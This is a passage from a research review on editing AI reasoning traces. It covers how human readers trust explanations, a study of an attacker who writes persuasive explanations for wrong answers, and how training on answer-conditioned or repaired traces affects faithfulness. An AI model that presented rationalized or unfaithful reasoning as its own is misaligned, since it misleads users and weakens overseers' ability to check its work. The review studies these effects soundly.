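Kim and colleagues found the same pattern with more people. When there were no links to sources, adding an explanation raised acceptance of right answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, and of wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. Acceptance of wrong answers started higher, leaving less room for an increase, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. People rated the quality of the justification almost the same for right and wrong answers, at 5.52 and 5.51 out of 7.

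In the study by Palod and colleagues, participants were least likely to accept wrong answers when they saw arguments on both sides. Herrewijnen and colleagues similarly recommend that models used in medicine set out the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. An answer-fixed repair does the opposite by removing whatever in the trace counted against the answer.

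### What readers think they have learned about the model

People rated the supporting explanation most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, even though a different model, DeepSeek-V3, had written it afterwards. They rated the raw trace least helpful, although it was the only one of the texts that R1 had in its input when it answered. R1 may not have followed its trace closely, but DeepSeek-V3 had no record of R1's internal activity to draw on. People seem to have rated how well they could follow the explanation rather than how well it described the model, which they couldn't judge.

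People judged answers less accurately when they found the trace helpful. When they rated a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and were right 55.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% and 66.7% when they rated it unhelpful. Palod and colleagues note that most of the answers with traces rated unhelpful were wrong, so a confusing trace was a useful warning. Tidying the trace could remove that warning. But people may have called a trace helpful because they already believed the answer, in which case tidying would matter less.

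In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy and colleagues tested more directly whether readers can tell how a model uses its trace. They took traces for easy maths problems from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, deleted one sentence at a time, and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If the new version meant something different, they counted the deleted sentence as having influenced it. They then showed 80 people a trace with four sentences marked and asked them to pick the only one that had influenced a particular later sentence.

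Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, while guessing would have given 25%. None scored above 48% over the 50 questions, and neither a scientific background nor taking longer helped. On half the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, but that sentence was correct only 40% of the time. Participants did better on traces from R1 (37.8%) than on those from Qwen (20.9%).

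One question was about a man who runs 60-metre sprints, and the target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model moved on to planning what to find first. The natural choice was an earlier sentence that had restated the sprint length.

This example also shows a limit of the test. The model could have copied the 60 from the original question, which would explain why deleting the sentence that repeated it made no difference. The correct choice explains why the model wrote that sentence at that point, but not where it got the number. Readers might do better if researchers asked them about the source of a number. Still, Tutek and colleagues also found in a small rating study that readers' impressions of a step poorly predicted its effect on the model.

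### Good arguments for wrong answers

People may also respond differently to an argument depending on how plausible the answer seemed beforehand. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) had people rate a correct and an incorrect answer to each of 100 common-sense questions, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). GPT-4o had written a short argument for each answer and another against it. One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The argument for "bedroom" was that it is a quiet space without disturbances, and the argument against it was that many people share one.

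The table compares average ratings with those that other people had given the same answers, without any argument, in an earlier study.

| Questions and answer | No argument | Argument for | Argument against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social situations, correct | 4.10 | 3.84 | 2.72 | 3.36 |
| Social situations, incorrect | 2.34 | 2.81 | 1.85 | 2.39 |
| General knowledge, correct | 4.35 | 3.91 | 3.28 | 3.70 |
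| General knowledge, incorrect | 2.41 | 2.86 | 1.96 | 2.24 |

A supporting argument raised the ratings of incorrect answers by almost half a point but lowered those of correct ones. On questions about social situations, this reduced the gap between correct and incorrect answers from 1.76 points to 1.03. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes listeners wonder whether it is in doubt. If so, adding detailed steps to support an answer that readers already accept could make it less convincing. A repair that only changes £6 to £8 wouldn't have this problem, because it adds no argument.

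These results differ from those of Palod and colleagues, whose participants accepted more right answers after reading a supporting explanation. The exam problems were too hard for most of them, so they started with little confidence in any answer. Arguments on both sides didn't help with the common-sense questions either, lowering the ratings of correct answers by about 0.7 points and barely changing those of incorrect ones.

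Some explanations are written to make a wrong answer look right. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) studied an attacker who can't change a system's answer but can control how the system explains it. They had a Llama model write explanations for right and wrong answers to MMLU exam questions, varying the type of reasoning, evidence, tone and layout. Each of 205 people saw 10 right answers and 30 wrong ones, rated their trust in each from 1 to 7, and said what they based the rating on.

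In about 65% of cases, people said they based their judgment on the explanation. In those cases, average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. When people relied on their own knowledge, average trust was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. The explanations that raised trust in wrong answers most resembled expert writing, with citations or statistics and a neutral tone. Flattery and emotional appeals usually worked less well.

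An editor who keeps a wrong answer and looks for plausible reasons to support it may produce much the same text as this attacker, without meaning to deceive anyone. Readers who rely on the explanation would have little to help them notice the mistake.

But Fan and colleagues made persuasion easier by having a language model rate the explanations for trustworthiness and discarding the lowest-rated ones after a manual check. They also had no condition without explanations, so the results don't show how much trust the explanations added. People chose what to base their ratings on, and those who used their own knowledge probably did so on questions they knew something about.

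### Whether readers can check

Explanations had a much better effect in a study using questions from the LSAT, an American law school admission test. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 students ten logical-reasoning questions with answers from ChatGPT-5, six right and four wrong. The students chose their own answers after seeing the model's, with or without further help. The researchers counted a recovery when the model was wrong and the student chose the correct answer.

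| Help with the model's answer | Agreed with right answers (%) | Recovered from wrong answers (%) | Overall accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5 | 27.5 | 48.5 |
| Model's explanation | 89.2 | 47.5 | 72.5 |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3 | 36.2 | 55.5 |
| Model's stated probabilities | 55.0 | 35.0 | 47.0 |

The model's explanations helped students use its right answers and reject its wrong ones. Students who saw the explanations were more accurate than the model, which scored 60%. A convincing explanation therefore doesn't have to make people worse at detecting errors.

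However, Cohen and colleagues had asked ChatGPT-5 for one or two sentences on every answer choice, which could help a student see that another option was better, but an answer-fixed repair supports only the answer it keeps. Each condition also had only 20 students and the same ten questions, so the exact figures may not carry over to other groups or questions.

The same researchers found no such benefit on visual puzzles, where people had to work out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. In one experiment, 27 people answered each puzzle alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and finally after seeing an explanation in words or a heatmap. Seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, while confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, went from 3.66 to 3.61. The explanations then raised confidence to 3.81 but not accuracy, which was 48.8%. In a larger experiment with 100 people, those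 who saw a written explanation recovered from only 16.2% of the AI's errors, although the differences between the kinds of help were not significant.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that verbal explanations work better for verbal arguments than for puzzles about shapes, where readers must translate the words back into a picture. Someone answering an LSAT question can compare each statement in the explanation with the passage. But the studies also used different models and kinds of explanation, so the type of task may not be the only reason their results differ.

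In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 125 people check worked solutions to school maths problems. Most of the solutions contained a planted error. People detected 73.5% of errors with ordinary step-by-step text and 85.6% with an interactive diagram that linked each result to the numbers behind it. They also took about seven seconds less per problem with the diagram. Zhou and colleagues changed the presentation of the solutions but not their content. An editor could likewise make a trace easier to follow while leaving its errors visible.

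The form of an explanation may hardly matter when the task is easy enough. *ReTrace* (2025) tested visual displays of reasoning traces on simple questions. People who read the raw trace judged 17 of 18 answers correctly, and those who used the displays did no better. Some people became more doubtful when they saw the model repeatedly checking itself, but most said that understanding the reasoning made them trust it more. Removing false starts from a trace could therefore reassure some readers but make the reasoning harder for others to understand.

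Fan and colleagues also found that participants trusted wrong answers to easy questions about one point less than wrong answers to hard ones. Editing an explanation probably matters most on hard questions, where readers are least likely to notice that the repaired argument is wrong.

Giving readers something to check may help more than improving the explanation. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, links to sources alone lowered acceptance of wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% and raised acceptance of right ones from 67.2% to 73.4%. When an explanation accompanied the links, acceptance of wrong answers rose back to 76.9%. People opened at least one link in only about a quarter of cases, but when the answer they were given was wrong, those who opened one answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't.

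## What models learn from traces written to fit an answer

Developers collect reasoning traces to train other models, so a repaired trace can shape how a later model reasons. Training on a trace makes the model more likely to produce each of its tokens, given the question and the tokens before it. If a developer trains a model on the repaired pens trace, the model becomes slightly more likely to write "4 × £2 = £8" before answering a similar question.

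An edit that misdescribes how the original model reasoned could therefore still improve a model trained on the edited trace. The risk is that the editor knew the answer, which the new model won't have when it reasons. The clearest case is an answer-conditioned trace, which a model writes after seeing the answer. Such traces come from P(r | q, a), but a model trained on them has to draw its own traces from P(r | q).

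### STaR and its hints

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used answer-conditioned traces to help train a model on its own reasoning. The model, GPT-J, wrote a trace and an answer for each question in a training set. They kept the traces that ended in the right answer, trained the original model on them, and repeated the process with the improved model.

A model learns nothing in this loop from questions it can't solve, so for those the researchers put the right answer in the prompt as a hint and had the model write a trace that led to it. They called this step "rationalization". They then removed the hint from the training example, "as if the model had come up with the rationale without the hint", which makes the step a rationalization in the critical sense of the word too.

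The hints raised accuracy slightly on standard tests, from 68.8% to 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and from 10.1% to 10.7% on GSM8K. The effect on addition was larger. After one round of training with hints, GPT-J's accuracy on two-digit sums rose from below 1% to 32%.

Zelikman and colleagues checked only the final answers, so some poor reasoning got through. In one common pattern, the trace stated that the answer must have a certain property, then asserted without further argument that the chosen option had it. Even so, crowdworkers who ranked explanations by how well they justified the answer tended to prefer the trained model's explanations to ones people had written for the same questions. The researchers took this as a sign that good explanations are hard to get from people, not that the model reasoned at a human level.

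### The same problems, with and without the answer

STaR's hinted traces were for harder questions than its other traces, so its results can't show what the hint did to the reasoning. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of trace on the same 935 maths problems. Qwen3-8B wrote both sets. For one set, the prompt contained only the problem. For the other, it also contained the right answer and a request for reasoning that arrived at it. The researchers kept only traces that ended in the right answer, then trained a copy of Qwen3-8B on each set in the same way.

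The table shows how accurate the two copies were on new questions, averaged over three training runs.

| Test | Trained on traces written without the answer (%) | Trained on answer-conditioned traces (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 95.4 | 90.5 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 95.1 | 78.9 |
| Minerva (graduate science and engineering) | 48.7 | 38.5 |
| AIME 2024–2025 (olympiad-level maths) | 71.7 | 44.4 |
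| MMLU (multiple choice, many subjects) | 54.8 | 54.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (multiple choice, graduate science) | 37.6 | 40.2 |

Qwen3-8B had scored 95.2% on MATH-500 before any of this training, so the ordinary traces left its score about the same and the answer-conditioned traces lowered it. The loss was about 20 points on the two hardest levels, with none on the easiest problems. The answer-conditioned traces were also shorter, so Lee and colleagues cut the ordinary traces to match, to check whether length was the cause. The copy trained on those shortened traces still scored 95.0%.

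Most of the harm came from asking the model to reach the answer rather than from showing it the answer. When the prompt showed the answer but told the model to derive it from scratch and reveal it only at the end, a copy trained on the resulting traces scored 90.7%. Two more neutral instructions, also with the answer visible, gave 93.7% and 94.3%. This is mildly encouraging because editors usually know the answer. Asking them to check each step may do less harm than asking them for steps that lead to the answer.

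The researchers also measured the answer-first rate, the share of traces that state the right answer within their first fifth. This only requires finding where the answer first appears in the text, whereas the early answering test involves interrupting the model. The rate was 26.6% for ordinary traces, 47.4% for answer-conditioned ones, and 36.0% under the instruction to derive the answer first.

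They then split the answer-conditioned traces by this measure and trained a copy on each group. In one run, the copy trained on the 438 traces with an early answer scored 64.2%, and the copy trained on the other 497 scored 86.2%. Copies trained on ordinary traces for the same two groups of problems scored 94.0% and 94.8%, so differences between the problems don't explain the gap.

Lee and colleagues also edited the 438 traces, deleting the one line in each that first stated the answer, typically about 1.4% of the text. Another copy of the model, trained on the edited traces, scored 88.8%, recovering most of the loss. The edit made the traces much better training data, but it also removed the plainest sign that the model that wrote them had known the answer all along and worked towards it.

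The pattern held for eight other models, which lost between 1.2 and 29.8 points on MATH-500. The loss was usually larger for models whose answer-first rate rose more when they saw the answer. In programming, the share of test problems solved also fell, from 68.3% to 58.8%, even though every program in the training data passed its tests.

Lee and colleagues suggest that MMLU and GPQA-Diamond showed no penalty because such questions need little derivation. This is plausible for MMLU but less so for GPQA-Diamond. Boppana and colleagues found that, on graduate-level science questions, models did more of their real reasoning in the text. GPQA-Diamond also has only 198 questions, so a modest penalty could have gone unnoticed.

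When Lee and colleagues imitated STaR by adding hinted traces only for problems Qwen3-8B had failed, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 95.2% to 91.2%. Hints had helped GPT-J in the original STaR experiments, perhaps because it started out much weaker than Qwen3-8B. With worked examples in its prompt, GPT-J solved only 3.1% of GSM8K problems, so hints gave it material it could not have produced otherwise.

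### Measuring how far a trace depends on its answer

Peng and colleagues tried to measure an answer's influence on a trace more directly. They worked mainly with open-ended chatbot requests, where the "answer" A is a whole written response to the query Q. They defined three kinds of anchoring.

Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's distinctive words that also appear in the trace R. Words already in the query don't count, and rarer words count for more.

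Trajectory anchoring measures how much seeing the answer reduces the model's uncertainty about what to write next. With H for entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, it is:

trajectory anchoring = average over tokens of [H(next token | Q, R so far) − H(next token | Q, A, R so far)]

A trace can score highly without containing a single word of the answer, if knowing the answer makes each next word easier to predict.

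Probabilistic anchoring measures how much of the model's surprise at the answer disappears once it has read the trace:

probabilistic anchoring = [surprise(A | Q) − surprise(A | Q, R)] ÷ surprise(A | Q)

Surprise here is the average number of bits per token. If the answer averages 2 bits per token without the trace and 0.5 with it, the score is (2 − 0.5) ÷ 2, or 0.75. A high score isn't necessarily a fault, because a sound derivation should make its conclusion easy to predict. The repaired pens trace would score well above zero for that reason alone.

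The table shows scores for traces that Qwen3-4B wrote while it could see the answer. Peng and colleagues rescaled the scores against reference traces, and lower scores mean less dependence on the answer.

| Instruction | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain how to get from the query to the answer | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Don't reveal the answer until the end | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
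| The same, with threats | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Write an outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the model to hide the answer raised trajectory anchoring by about 5 points. Peng and colleagues compare this to the finding that people told not to think of a white bear think of it more, because they have to keep checking for the thought. The scores fit that explanation but don't show that the model was checking for the answer.

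Peng and colleagues call the outline in the last row a structural skeleton. The model first lists the steps, giving each a label such as "plan", "inference" or "backtrack" and a short description without values. For the pens, the outline might be "plan: find the number of packs; inference: multiply by the price; inference: subtract from the payment". The model then writes the full trace from this outline. In a stronger version, the researchers first train a model to write such outlines and traces.

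They trained several models on the resulting traces. These are the scores for Qwen3-8B:

| Training traces | Arena-Hard (open-ended requests) | MultiChallenge (long conversations) | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 58.1 | 70.0 |
| Plain instruction | 50.8 | 38.2 | 49.5 | 33.3 |
| Hide the answer | 51.5 | 35.5 | 51.0 | 35.0 |
| Outline first | 56.3 | 39.4 | 53.2 | 40.0 |
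| Outline first, specially trained writer | 59.5 | 41.2 | 56.6 | 44.2 |

The outlines beat the other instructions on every test, but on AIME all the trained versions did far worse than the untrained model. Peng and colleagues attribute part of this to a lack of competition maths in the training data, and the table has no version trained on traces written without the answer, so the drop can't be attributed to the visible answer alone. They made that comparison on a smaller set of open-ended requests, where training on ordinary traces gave a score of 45.2. Training on traces written with the answer visible lowered the score slightly, to 44.0, but adding an outline raised it to 48.2.

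The outlined traces are still answer-conditioned, because the model sees the answer while it writes both the outline and the trace. Their lower scores mean only that the answer shaped the wording less.

### Phrases and hesitations

A model trained on such traces can copy their superficial features. In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026), a student model learned from a teacher that could see the solution to each problem. At test time the student saw only the question, yet it sometimes wrote phrases such as "the given solution". An editor would probably delete such a phrase, but the reasoning around it might depend just as much on a solution the student can't see.

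*One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) tests for this dependence by replacing the right answer in a teacher's prompt with a random wrong one and counting how often the teacher's reasoning leads to it. Teachers that had relied on seeing the answer reached the wrong one four to five times as often as teachers guided by a learned prompt. Someone using a model to edit traces could run the same check before trusting its edits.

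Editors also tend to remove hesitation. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), researchers trained two models on 800 of their own traces, written without expressions of uncertainty. Every trace had a correct answer, but accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 13.3% to 6.7% for one model and from 16.7% to 3.3% for the other. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the larger drop is from five correct answers to one. With Xiao and colleagues' mental-health data, by contrast, removing hesitation was part of a rewriting that improved the model. Hesitation may be more useful to a model that has to search for a solution than to one that has to give a clear judgment.

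### When a training trace has a wrong step and a right answer

These losses of accuracy don't show that the later models' traces are unfaithful. A trace that gives the answer early may accurately show that the model had already reached it. Most of the studies also concern whole traces written to fit an answer. The pens repair changes one number in a trace that a model wrote without being given the answer, so training on the repaired trace may do a model much less harm, or none.

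Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, came closer to the case of a single flawed step. They trained very small models on chains such as:

> 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The arithmetic wraps around at 97, so −1 becomes 96. In some of the training chains, the researchers replaced the 18 with a random number but kept the 96. Like the original pens trace, those chains had a wrong middle step and a right answer. In other chains, they changed a number in the question instead.

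After training, the researchers changed the middle step in new chains and checked whether the models' answers changed too. When few of the training chains had contained a wrong step, the answers did change, so the models were using the step. Above a certain error rate, the models still wrote a middle step but ignored it and worked out the answer from the question. The threshold depended on how often the question contained wrong numbers, since the models learned to rely on whichever part predicted the answer better. With wrong numbers in 1% of questions and 10% of middle steps, a model first learned to use the step, then became uncertain whenever the step and the question disagreed, and finally ignored the step. With those rates reversed, the model kept using the step.

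This is the best evidence here for repairing training data. Correcting the middle steps would lower the error rate, and a model trained on the corrected chains would be more likely to depend on the steps it writes. A repair could then make a later model's traces more faithful even if it hid how the earlier model had reached its answer. But Wang and colleagues varied the number of errors and did not test an editor. Their errors were random numbers in chains with one intermediate step, while real traces are much longer, and an editor who knows the answer may introduce mistakes that happen to support it. The researchers caution against applying the results widely without tests on large language models.

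### Valid training traces and invalid results

Training a model only on valid traces doesn't guarantee that it will write valid ones. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on artificial school maths problems, using only valid traces of up to 15 operations. A program generated the problems, so it could also check whether each step used the right quantities.

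On new problems with 15 operations, 0.5% of the model's correct answers came with an invalid trace. On problems with 23 operations, longer than any it had trained on, the share was 31.6%. Just over half of those invalid traces had no errors of format or arithmetic, so a reader who checked only the arithmetic would have accepted them. The program found their faults only by comparing the steps with the problem, and usually the fault was a step that used the wrong quantity.

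Some of these faults are minor. In the researchers' example, a step that adds the wrong quantity fails the check even if that quantity happens to equal the right one. The arithmetic also wraps around at 23, so faulty reasoning is more likely to reach the right answer than it would be in ordinary sums.

Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on damaged traces. In one version, they jumbled the words in the opening sentences of each trace, about a fifth of the text. The model learned to write jumbled openings, and none of its traces were valid, but it still solved 98.5% of the 15-operation problems, compared with 24.7% for a model that wrote no trace. A trace can therefore greatly help a model even if a person couldn't follow it, and an editor who made it readable might remove whatever the model was using. The researchers state that they did not measure whether any of the traces were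 faithful.

How often traces included unnecessary steps also depended on the training data. Earlier work had treated the lack of unnecessary steps in such traces as evidence that models plan which quantities to calculate. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that calculated everything in the problem, the share of 15-operation traces without unnecessary steps fell from 99.9% to 40.2%. An editor who removes unnecessary steps from every training trace may therefore produce a model that seems to plan carefully because it has learned to write that way.

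### Correcting a step and letting the model answer again

Some researchers repair a trace and then discard the old answer. In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) do this for maths problems a model got wrong. The model compares its failed trace with a reference solution, finds its first mistake and writes a replacement for that one step. The researchers delete everything after the mistake, and the model continues from the correction to a new answer.

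For the version of the pens trace that ended in £4, this would mean changing £6 to £8, deleting "The change is £4" and letting the model finish.

They tested this on 334 problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed in all of 128 attempts, allowing 32 new attempts at each. The model solved 29 problems at least once when it continued from its original mistake, 40 when it started over, and 80 when it continued from the correction. Even after a correction, the average success rate was only 1.56%. When the model wrote its corrections without seeing the reference solution, it solved 47 problems.

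Yang and colleagues trained the model on the original steps up to the mistake, followed by the correction, and left out the rest. They also discarded any correction that contained the final answer. In a separate comparison on 235 problems, a model trained this way solved 202, while one that also trained on the successful continuations solved 111. Yang and colleagues suggest that copying a complete solution narrows what the model tries later.

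They also showed the model the reference and had it rewrite its whole failed solution, but training on those rewrites worked less well than training on single corrections. The base model found the rewrites less probable than the corrected traces, which kept most of the model's own words. This suggests that small repairs work better than complete rewrites, although the two kinds of training data also differed in whether they included the rest of the solution.

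The corrections in this method still come from a model that has seen a solution, so they contain knowledge the original attempt lacked. But the new answer can be wrong, which lets the researchers check whether a correction helped.
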